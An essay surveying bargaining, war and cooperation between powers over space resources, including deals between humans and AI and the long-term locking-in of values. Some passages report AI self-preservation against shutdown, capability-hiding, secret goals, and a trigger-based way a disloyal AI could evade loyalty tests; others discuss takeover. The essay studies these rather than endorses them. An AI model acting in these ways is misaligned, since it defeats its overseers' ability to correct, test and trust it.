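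This can happen even if B does not fear a future attack, because B fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger. Very fast industrial growth could shift power this much within months. One remedy Fearon notes is for the rising power to give away some of its new strength. European states called this "compensation" when they let a rival gain territory to match their own gains. If one power built solar collectors faster than its neighbour, it could hand over enough of them to keep the balance steady.

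The rising power could also try to prove that it will behave well. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over another. Only the rising state knows whether it would use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, and the other may attack while it still can. The rising state therefore has to show that it is unwilling to fight, whereas in most models of this kind a state tries to show that it is willing. A promise would not be convincing, since a state that planned to break it would make it too. A convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice that such a state would refuse to make, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

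### Trade between different values

Avoiding war is worth more if the two sides want different things. Suppose a power with satiable preferences can get 99% of what it wants from a single star, while its rival has linear preferences. The table shows what share of its ideal outcome each power gets, excluding the damage from fighting.

| Outcome | Satiable power | Linear power |
|---|---|---|
| They fight for everything at even odds | 50% on average | 50% on average |
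| They split every galaxy equally | Almost 100% | 50% |
| The satiable power keeps the Solar System and the linear power takes the rest | 99% | Almost 100% |

The linear power gives up one star out of roughly 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The satiable power has a weak bargaining position, since it would accept a hundredth of a star rather than fight at even odds. But the linear power would gain almost nothing by offering that little instead of a whole star.

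In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to moral disagreements. In their example, most people have fairly ordinary values, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a utopia and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both would get a future close to the best they could imagine, even if the minority were small.

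Powers could also trade because they wanted different kinds of places, or because some were more patient or more willing to take risks. Sometimes the same resources could serve two aims. If one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who were both blissful and wise.

Two powers with linear preferences have much less to gain from trade. If each wants to fill the universe with its own favourite kind of mind, every galaxy one gets is a loss to the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that similar values can make this worse. Two groups that both care about worship but believe in different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares about the environment.

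More powers may come to have linear preferences as they grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to satisfy their easily met wants first, then spend their wealth on whatever they never tire of. The timing of a bargain therefore matters, because a group that would give up distant galaxies today in return for health and comfort may refuse the same offer once it is healthy and comfortable.

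MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for trade and for moral agreement helped raise his estimate to 5–10%. It is still low partly because the best future might require resources that people with other linear preferences also want, and partly because of threats.

### Threats

A power that can make binding agreements can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that a group might modify itself so that it would carry out such a threat.

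Threats can do great harm even if they are rarely carried out. Suppose powers spend 99% of all resources on things that someone considers morally good, and 1% on carrying out threats. If that person considers each unit spent on carrying out threats 100 times as bad as each other unit is good, the harm slightly outweighs the good. They might then prefer a universe without trade to one with trade and occasional threats.

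Powers could agree to ban threats, but those that expected to gain from making them might not join. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and that little has been written about it publicly because describing threats can make them more likely.

### Ways to make promises binding

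Powers with the right technology might be able to solve the problem of trust by making agreements they cannot break. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which penalise a party for breaking its word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Treaties usually rely on penalties, but machines might be able to make hard commitments because people or other machines can read and rewrite their programs.

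**Verifiable source code.** In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both powers submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because any change to its program makes the other attack. This rule is fragile, since a harmless difference between the programs would start a war. Later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

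To use this method, each power must:

- see the program that really controls the other's weapons, and not a decoy,
- understand the program well enough to predict what it will do,
- know that the other has no hidden forces under different control, and
- know that nobody can change the program afterwards.

Today's AI systems would fail the second test. Developers can check that two copies of a neural network contain the same numbers, but they can't prove how either will behave in a new situation. A more capable AI might be able to write a simpler program that would pass the test and put that program in charge of its weapons.

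Binding commitments can also cause wars, as the economist Thomas Schelling noticed when he imagined bargainers whose irrevocable letters cross in the post. With the original odds, A might bind itself to fight if offered less than 0.69, while B binds itself to fight if offered less than 0.49. Meeting either demand would leave both better off than war, but the demands add up to 1.18, so both can't be met. Two powers ten light years apart could each be committed for a decade before learning of the other's commitment.

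**Jointly built successors.** Instead of inspecting each other, the powers could build a new AI together, watch every step of its construction and hand over their weapons and industry to it. The new AI would enforce their agreement. They would have to agree on its design, make sure that neither had put a secret loyalty into it, and find any forces that either had kept back. The handover is dangerous if one side disarms before the other. Handing over 1% at a time would reduce the danger, because a side that stopped cooperating would be only one step ahead.

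**Merged goals.** The new AI would need a goal that combined those of its makers. Suppose A and B both have linear preferences and a is the share of resources that serves A's goal. An obvious choice is to weight the goals by each side's chance of winning and maximise

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a).

But this is highest when a = 1, so B would get nothing. If the AI instead maximised

a<sup>0.6</sup>(1 − a)<sup>0.4</sup>,

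it would give A exactly 0.6, which is inside the range that both prefer to war. The two powers therefore have to agree on the formula as well as the weights. They must also trust that the new AI will keep its goal as it spreads and copies itself.

### Deals between humans and AI

Humans could try to make such bargains with AI systems while they still control the computers, power stations and factories that the systems need. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyses this situation for misaligned AIs of "moderate power", which might win a fight with humanity but could also lose. By default, the AI's owner can switch it off or retrain it, so the AI has reason to strike first. Humans who know this also have reason to strike first. The payoffs below are illustrative.

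| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Granting AIs a right not to be switched off would not reliably keep the peace. Humans could later withdraw the right, and it would work only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving AIs enough to keep them peaceful would leave humans no better off controlling them than leaving them alone. A contract not to fight would also fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover.

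Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, and each leaves both sides slightly better off. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, trade becomes worth more than a successful attack after 1,667 exchanges.

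Discounting can defeat Salib and Goldstein's argument, though they leave it out and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. If each exchange counts 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade together is worth at most 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 it must exceed. Trade can exceed that threshold only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months would have little reason to value trade over many years.

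Even when both parties are patient, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither wants to be trading while the other attacks. Legal rights might help by showing each side that the other intends to cooperate. Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among humans. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But human societies that trade usually continue to need each other, whereas AI may stop needing people.

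Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, develops this objection. Human leverage has two sources: what the AI would lose without human help, and the damage people could do if bargaining failed. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

D + F > N,

where D is the share of the AI's output that depends on humans, F is the share they could destroy in a conflict and N is the share of resources they need to stay that well off. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 10% of them. If the AI depends on humans for 15% of its output and they could destroy 2%, their leverage is 17% and a good deal is possible. If dependence falls to 5%, leverage falls to 7% and it is not.

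Meeting this condition does not guarantee humans a good deal. A skilled AI negotiator might pay them only enough to keep them working. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, it can play them off against each other, and each gets no more than it would have without a deal. The leverage may also belong to only a few people. For example, a small group that controlled all advanced chips could do well while everyone else became poorer.

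Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation with a sufficiently powerful AI would end, but they think the AI would have to be so powerful that it could win a conflict with almost no risk or destruction, or have so much computing power that it gained nothing by leaving any work to people. They also suggest that courts should stop recognising an AI's property if it uses its wealth to become more able to harm humans. This would slow the shift in power, but only while courts could enforce it.

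According to Mohseni, Barnett holds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to hurt them. Mohseni agrees that this could be right if AIs have satiable goals and people want only material comfort. It would not protect people who also wanted the power to correct the AI, or people who held resources that an AI with linear preferences could use.

A party with temporary leverage does best to make a lasting agreement before that leverage disappears. In Mohseni's model, humans can halt AI development after a first period or let the AI become more powerful. If the AI cannot commit to offering fair terms later, humans may halt development even when continuing could have benefited both. The AI, aligned or not, is then better off hiding its abilities, because humans would stop it if they knew how capable it was. Mohseni therefore recommends against basing the decision to halt on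 capability alone.

Some proposals concern much weaker AIs. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider an AI that secretly has its own goals but probably could not take over. Its developers could offer it resources in the future if it worked honestly now or revealed its goals. The AI might accept because a newer model with different goals will probably replace it soon, leaving it little to gain by refusing. But developers control almost everything the AI sees, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. To be believed, a company would need a record of keeping such promises, preferably one that outsiders could confirm.

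### Who may claim resources in space

Any bargain over the Solar System would start from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty allows all countries to explore and use space, but none may appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. Countries must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Some government would therefore be responsible for an AI that belonged to a company, but the treaty has no rules for an AI that answers to nobody.

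The treaty is unclear about who owns material removed from a celestial body. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have treated the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Under the American interpretation, a company could not own Mercury but might own every tonne of rock it removed. The treaty sets no limit on how much it may take.

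Countries can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. A country whose space industry was already doubling every month could be far ahead of its rivals before its obligations ended.

Governments may find it too hard to agree on a permanent division of space before anyone knows what the resources are worth or who will be able to reach them. They could instead sign a temporary agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, began this way. Eleven countries signed interim agreements in 1964, when the United States had most of the technology. The American company Comsat held about 61% of the investment and votes. The members then negotiated permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

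Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought have proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. An agreement on space could use the same approach by allowing research and small-scale mining while postponing large claims. The leader would accept a smaller share later in return for cooperation now. The United States kept its side of the Intelsat bargain, but its lead was shrinking and it needed other countries as customers and as hosts for ground stations. A leader whose advantage was growing would have more reason to refuse to renegotiate, so a temporary agreement would also need to limit how far ahead anyone could get before it expired.

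### How AI agents behave in tests

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents cooperate when they could gain by acting selfishly. In the best-known version of the resource-sharing study by Piatti and colleagues, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can fish forever if each takes 10 tonnes a month, but if each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Most of the simulated societies in the study collapsed, but the agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

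These agents often failed to work out, or act on, the long-term effects of what they were all doing, even though they could punish an enemy and verify its weapons. More capable models might therefore avoid this kind of collapse but still face every problem in Fearon's model.

Repeated games test how agents respond to each other. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play simple games for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated with cooperative partners, but if a partner betrayed it once, it never cooperated again. It did badly in a game where two players prefer different meeting places but would rather meet than not. People often take turns in this game, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. GPT-4 is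 now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how the newest models play.

Agents that negotiate in words may be too willing to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a finding that language models seek agreement more than people do, which makes bargaining more efficient but may make the results more unequal. A tougher agent can easily exploit one that dislikes leaving without a deal, so competition could favour the tougher agents.

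The closest test of the problems Fearon described is a tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. Anthropic's Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Google's Gemini in 71% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude treated unpredictability as a strategy in 14% of its turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. The models also understood bluffing. In one game, Gemini distinguished its public ideological fervour from its private, pragmatic calculations.

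## Reasons to cooperate with those who cannot enforce it

A civilisation with a nearly complete Dyson swarm would have little to fear from people and little to gain from trading with them, so ordinary bargaining would give it no reason to leave Earth alone. It might still do so even if it were not kind, either because of how distant civilisations behave or because something more powerful might be watching.

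### Choices as evidence about other choices

Suppose 20 people who think alike must each choose, without talking to each other, whether to take $5 or give $2 to every other player. They get $5 each if everyone takes the money and $38 each if everyone gives. A player who expects the others to reason the same way has a reason to give, because giving is evidence that the others will give too. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". When he tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues for a 1983 article, 14 chose the selfish option.

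Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies the idea to civilisations too far apart ever to meet. This is now usually called evidential cooperation. A civilisation that promotes the values of distant strangers gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are promoting its own. The idea requires that there be many civilisations, as there would be in an infinite universe, and that they care about places they will never see.

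Suppose helping costs a civilisation 1 and gives a distant one 3, and the distant one faces the same choice. Let r be the chance that the other helps if this one helps, minus the chance that it helps if this one refuses. Helping changes the expected result by 3r − 1, so it pays when

3r > 1,

that is, when r is above a third.

| The other civilisation | Chance it helps if this one helps | Chance it helps if this one refuses | r | Expected gain from helping |
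|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| Close match | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Loose match | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 | −1 |

Weaker links between civilisations' decisions could matter if there are many civilisations. Imagine two billion, half with one set of values and half with another. Each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other half values. Suppose one civilisation's decision to help the other half makes every other civilisation 1 percentage point more likely to do the same. Ten million more civilisations in the other half then produce 30 million units of what the first civilisation values. Ten million that share its values also switch, which loses it 10 million units, so its net gain is about 20 million.

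The result reverses if the choice is evidence mainly about civilisations with the same values. If the link is 10 points for those civilisations and 1 point for the rest, helping loses 100 million units and gains 30 million. Oesterheld expects the link to hold between civilisations with different values too, because two minds can make decisions in the same way while wanting very different things.

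### Why causal decision theory rejects the step

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares only what its acts would cause. It holds fixed the things outside its control, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) put it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A distant civilisation's choice is outside its control. If that civilisation helps with probability q, helping is worth 3q − 1 and refusing is worth 3q, so refusing is better by 1 whatever q is, even when the other civilisation is an exact copy.

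Two copies that reason this way get nothing, when they could have had 2 each. Defenders of the causal theory reply that if one copy helped, it would have helped whatever the other did, so the other would have earned 3 by refusing. No experiment can settle this, because the two sides disagree about what would have happened if a copy had chosen differently. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% sided with the causal theory on the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, and about 20% sided against it. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theory.

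A causal agent would still arrange for some of this cooperation in advance, because before it copies itself it can build the habit of cooperating into all the copies. An expanding civilisation could do this with its own probes, but it would have no similar reason to help civilisations that already exist.

### When a civilisation knows it is the strongest

Oesterheld imagines a long line of players, each of whom can take $2 or give $5 to the next in line. Players who don't know their places have reason to give, because the player before them is probably reasoning the same way. But if everyone knows their place, the first player has nobody before them and takes the $2. The second player foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line.

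A dominant civilisation and humanity would stand in a similar line, since the strong can help the weak much more than the weak can help them. The civilisation would have this reason to spare people only while it thought stronger civilisations might exist. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide partly to keep each other uncertain.

Some decision theorists think an agent should be "updateless", meaning that it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned its position. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, the strong lose 1 by sparing the weak, and the weak gain 100 by surviving. If all civilisations follow the same policy, each has an expected gain of 49.5 from sparing the weak before it learns its position. A civilisation that turns out to be strong then loses 1 by keeping to the policy. Whether that would be rational is a separate dispute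 from the one over evidential reasoning, since an agent could accept evidential reasoning and still refuse to spare the weak.

Humans might not qualify for this help even if the reasoning is sound. Cooperators lose nothing by excluding agents who would never cooperate on such grounds. Oesterheld doubts that most people cooperate on these grounds in everyday life, and young children and animals cannot. People would then benefit only indirectly, if distant cooperators cared about beings like them. Oesterheld thinks those with very different values often all oppose premature death, war and extinction.

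Nobody has observed what distant civilisations want, and a small mistake about their values might make attempts to help them worthless. Yudkowsky's example is a future built without regard for the human dislike of boredom, in which one perfect experience repeats for ever. Oesterheld thinks that rough guesses could still do some good and that superintelligences would make better ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later research on evidential cooperation, but the organisation does not currently treat this research as a priority.

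### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, two parties that never communicate each predict what the other will do and act on that prediction. Suppose one power wants computers but has many living planets in its region, while another wants living planets but has mostly bare rock. The first could leave its living planets alone because it predicts that the second will build computers if, and only if, the first leaves those planets alone. Both would get more of what they value.

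Evidential cooperation relies on the parties reasoning alike. Acausal trade can work between very different minds, but it makes other demands:

- Each party has good reason to think that the other exists.
- Each can predict whether the other will keep its side of the bargain.
- Each knows what the other wants and can provide it locally.
- Both arrive at compatible terms without negotiating.

LessWrong's *Acausal trade* suggests that a superintelligence could infer that others exist, because greater intelligence is useful for many goals. Predicting what they would do is harder. The Alignment Forum's *Acausal trade* points out that the parties cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so they must rely on prediction alone. Their predictions can also become circular, since each party's choice depends on the other's. Neighbouring powers might avoid this by reading each other's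 programs, but distant civilisations would have to imagine likely minds and work out what those minds would do.

People make poor partners for such a trade. A superintelligence might predict them easily, but they could not tell an AI that would keep a bargain from one that would break it after taking control. If they would treat both the same, the AI gains nothing by keeping its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. For the trade to work, some more powerful party would have to reward the AI on their behalf.

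### Norms from powers that may already exist

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that more powerful parties probably exist. An infinite universe, for example, would contain infinitely many very advanced civilisations. He uses "cosmic host" for the power or powers whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the makers of a simulation that contains our world.

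The host could influence a distant civilisation it cannot reach. Its members might predict how that civilisation behaves and, depending on the prediction, do more or less of what it wants in regions they control. This is a form of acausal trade, so it depends on the distant civilisation making similar predictions about the host. A young civilisation might also come into direct contact with the host later.

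If the host's members share norms, a new superintelligence would have a selfish reason to follow them. Bostrom thinks it could have moral reasons too. In his analogy, a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if the traveller is strong enough to close it. A "good cosmic citizen" would cooperate widely and might keep some resources for its own purposes, within limits the norms set.

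Such norms might protect weak civilisations, but Bostrom's argument does not show that they would. The host might mainly want us to build a cooperative superintelligence, and might oppose delays that reduce the chance of our ever building one. If most of its members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control and shared a goal, they might prefer our AI to escape too. An AI that wanted to please them would then have a reason to act against people.

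*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand and whether advanced minds come to think alike. It adds that the idea may be mostly unfalsifiable. Bostrom accepts that people often do not know what cosmic norms would require, and that the host's members might be in conflict. An AI could therefore accept the whole argument and still not know what to do about Earth.

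### The possibility of a test

An AI that took over Earth might suspect that its world was a simulation, built to see how it would behave. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion to protect people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops the idea into a plan. If humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they would then simulate many societies that are about to build AGI. Matolcsi thinks these simulations could fool an AI that was barely able to take over the world. If they didn't, the humans could stage the test on real planets where life had evolved.

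An AI that took over in a simulation would receive ten real planets if it spared the simulated people, and at best a server to run on if it harmed them. To earn the planets, the AI must alter itself so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, before it is clever enough to tell whether its world is real. If the world is real, the AI can take the rest of the universe but remains unable to harm people.

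Let p be the probability that the AI is in such a test. If sparing people costs it one planet in the real world, it gains on average when

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Suppose one civilisation in 100 keeps control of its AI and runs ten tests, while AIs take over the other 99. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be any of these 109 AIs would put p at about 9.2%, just enough to make sparing people worthwhile. The successful civilisation gives away 100 planets so that the other 99 can each keep one. Matolcsi accepts that the plan amounts to acausal trade and that people would have to pay for it.

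One planet may be too small a reward for sparing Earth. If sparing Earth delayed the AI's expansion by a year, the AI would lose about a galaxy, and the reward would have to rise to about ten galaxies. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give that much, but fewer of its members might volunteer to do so.

The AI can be persuaded without a controversial decision theory, because its behaviour causes the reward if it is in a test. The simulators cannot cause an AI in an unreachable world to spare anyone, so they need a less ordinary motive. They would have to treat their choice as evidence about what happens elsewhere, or feel bound by an earlier promise. Matolcsi has promised to contribute and hopes a few other people will be enough to cover the rest.

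Soares doubts that enough humans will succeed. If success depended on 75 coincidences, each with even odds, only about one world in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> would succeed. That world could offer each of the others about a hundredth of a star if it gave away all of its roughly 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. Matolcsi replies that an AI should also consider worlds that diverged from ours as long as 200 years ago, because their chances may have been better. Soares also thinks survivors would struggle to guess what each AI wanted. The tests avoid this problem by using planets as the reward, which the AI can use largely as it likes.

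Other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. A civilisation of misaligned AIs, for example, could test for ruthless allies and reward AIs that wiped out their makers. If an AI thought both tests equally likely and equally rewarding, the incentives would cancel out. Matolcsi argues that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as misaligned AIs to simulate this period. This is plausible but speculative.

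### Threats across the same distance

A power that can offer rewards without contact may also be able to make threats. Suppose the threatener gains 4 if the target gives in, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The threat is then worth making only if the chance that the target gives in is above 20%. Others therefore have no motive to threaten a civilisation that would never give in, as long as they correctly predict that it would refuse. If they wrongly expect it to give in, they may make the threat and carry it out.

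People could become hostages even if the AI that controlled Earth had no interest in them. If a distant civilisation would give something up to keep them safe, the AI could gain by threatening to hurt them. Matolcsi opposes threatening AIs with torture and would let those that failed a test keep running on a server, so that the tests offer a reward rather than a threat. Other powers might be willing to make such threats.

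### What people could keep

Even if an AI accepted Matolcsi's offer, many people might die. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving humanity alone, and would reduce that number for each death during the takeover. The AI would still get two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but preserved them as conscious digital copies. It could get ten more by improving Earth in ways that its inhabitants did not really oppose.

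Survivors would keep Earth and lose almost everything beyond it. This loss matters little to someone who mainly wants their family to survive, but it is still a disaster for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. For the second person, the plan even makes matters slightly worse, because humans would give away planets in the outcomes where they succeed.

People could get much more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing such an AI's survival if it hands power to a successor aligned with humanity. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. An AI that cared only about its own survival would then do best to give up control, if it thought a test likely enough and trusted the successor to protect it.

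## Whether values and institutions would last across interstellar distances

An AI that promised to leave people free for a billion years would have to keep that promise through many repairs, upgrades and copies. No human institution has kept a commitment for nearly that long. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, but the old religion returned after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove most of the causes of such failures.

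They define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run fate changes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Human extinction would be one example, and so would many independent groups leaving in different directions, if no government could ever unite them again. Their main claim, about values, is that an institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, given AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person.

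They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that those who hold most of the world's economic and military power agree to set up the institution, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to. The idea previously had little detailed support, and Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier case for it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

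### Storing values and acting on them

Writing preserves people's words but not their judgement, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma created by new technology. An institution could instead store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders' brains or AIs that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders. Whenever its rules were unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

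The institution would also need staff to carry out its decisions. AI could replace human soldiers and officials, as it could in a coup. AI staff would not age or hand over to successors with different views, and their designers could copy any that proved loyal. Loyalty probably matters more than long life. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

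The AI staff would have to be aligned with the institution, which Finnveden and colleagues think would be easier than aligning AI in general. A dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability, spend as much time and money as it liked checking it, and forbid anyone to build something better. Even so, Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the staff could be aligned than that values could be stored or rivals suppressed. A misaligned AI that had taken power would face the same alignment problem when it built successors.

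### Correcting errors

Suppose an institution keeps n copies of its values, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the rest. Once a year the institution compares them and replaces any that disagree with the majority. In the worst case, where all the corrupted copies agree with each other, the majority is wrong if more than half fail in the same year. The probability of this is

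P = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>,

where p is 1%, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n, and the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a fault that corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance within a million years | Chance within a million years, with shared faults |
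|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 11 | 4.4 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 0.04% | 63% |
| 21 | 3.2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> | 3 in 100 billion | 63% |

Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority between 25 and 30 times less likely. Regular repairs are just as important. If nobody replaced corrupted copies, half of all copies would be wrong after 69 years, however many there were at the start.

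The same method protects calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses their most common answer. A calculation with w steps then takes work proportional to w log w, which is feasible even for a very long calculation. Random hardware faults are therefore a minor obstacle to lock-in.

### Where majority voting fails

Extra copies do not help against a fault they all share. Storing them far apart protects them from a meteor, but not from a mistake in the original or in the program that compares them.

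Deliberate tampering is also dangerous. An attacker who altered six copies out of eleven would win the vote, and the repair system would then overwrite the five sound ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing AI staff in thousands of simulated crises, but a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce. For example, it might rebel only when someone shows it the factors of a particular enormous number. The testers might be unable to find these factors, but the AI could check them with one multiplication. To discover such a plan, the institution would need to read the AI's internal computations, which nobody can yet do reliably.

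Values can also be ambiguous. Suppose the founders stored the instruction "preserve democracy", and citizens later learned to copy themselves. The instruction doesn't specify whether someone with a million copies gets a million votes. Eleven undamaged judges might split six to five, or all agree on an answer that would have horrified the founders. Error correction would detect no fault, because every machine had worked properly.

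Learning could also cause value drift. If an AI stored its goals separately from its knowledge, it could learn about the world without changing those goals. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and beliefs, so new experiences can change what they want. AI may work the same way.

As a remedy, Finnveden and colleagues propose giving several fresh copies of a judge the same facts in different orders. If the copies' answers depended on the order, the institution would know that something irrelevant was influencing them. Copies that had learned less could also supervise those that had learned more. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and avoid the subject from then on.

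A very cautious institution might ban philosophy or stop all technological progress. That would make its values easier to preserve, but it would also make any mistakes in them more likely to last. If it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

### Suppressing rivals

In the most extreme version of the plan, one loyal AI would watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or six times what the world now produces. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce the cost to about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price falls of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade.

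Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for places it did not control. Natural disasters would be a smaller worry, since an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

### What distance changes

A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience the wait for a reply as more than 8,000 years. A central government could not approve a colony's decisions or reset its AIs in time to prevent a revolt, so it would have to build loyalty into the colony before launch.

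Each probe would carry a complete copy of the institution, including its stored judges, supervisors and loyalty tests. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive even if distant colonies never communicated. The colonies might develop different methods, but they could all use the same procedure to settle disputes if they met again.

Every probe would carry any mistake the founders missed. The founders could send a correction later, but a colony whose values had changed might ignore it. A colony that accepted corrections would need to recognise forged ones for as long as it lasted.

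With enough colonies, some will almost certainly abandon their founders' values. If a billion colonies each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about a thousand will. If every colony can defend itself, the founders' values still prevail in 99.9999% of the settled systems. But if one rebel colony can conquer or destroy all the others, those values will almost certainly not survive.

### Whether divergence leads to war

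In the book *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement threatens human survival. According to Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, the argument mainly concerns the Solar System. Settlements on Mars or in space stations would be too scattered for a single government, and their inhabitants' bodies and values would diverge. If war broke out, Earth's strong gravity would make it easy to attack and hard to defend. Settlers who could redirect asteroids could use them as weapons. Deudney thinks humanity should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries.

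Fenwick objects that Deudney says little about AI or about the coercion needed to keep everyone at home. Fenwick also doubts that a war would kill everyone on every side.

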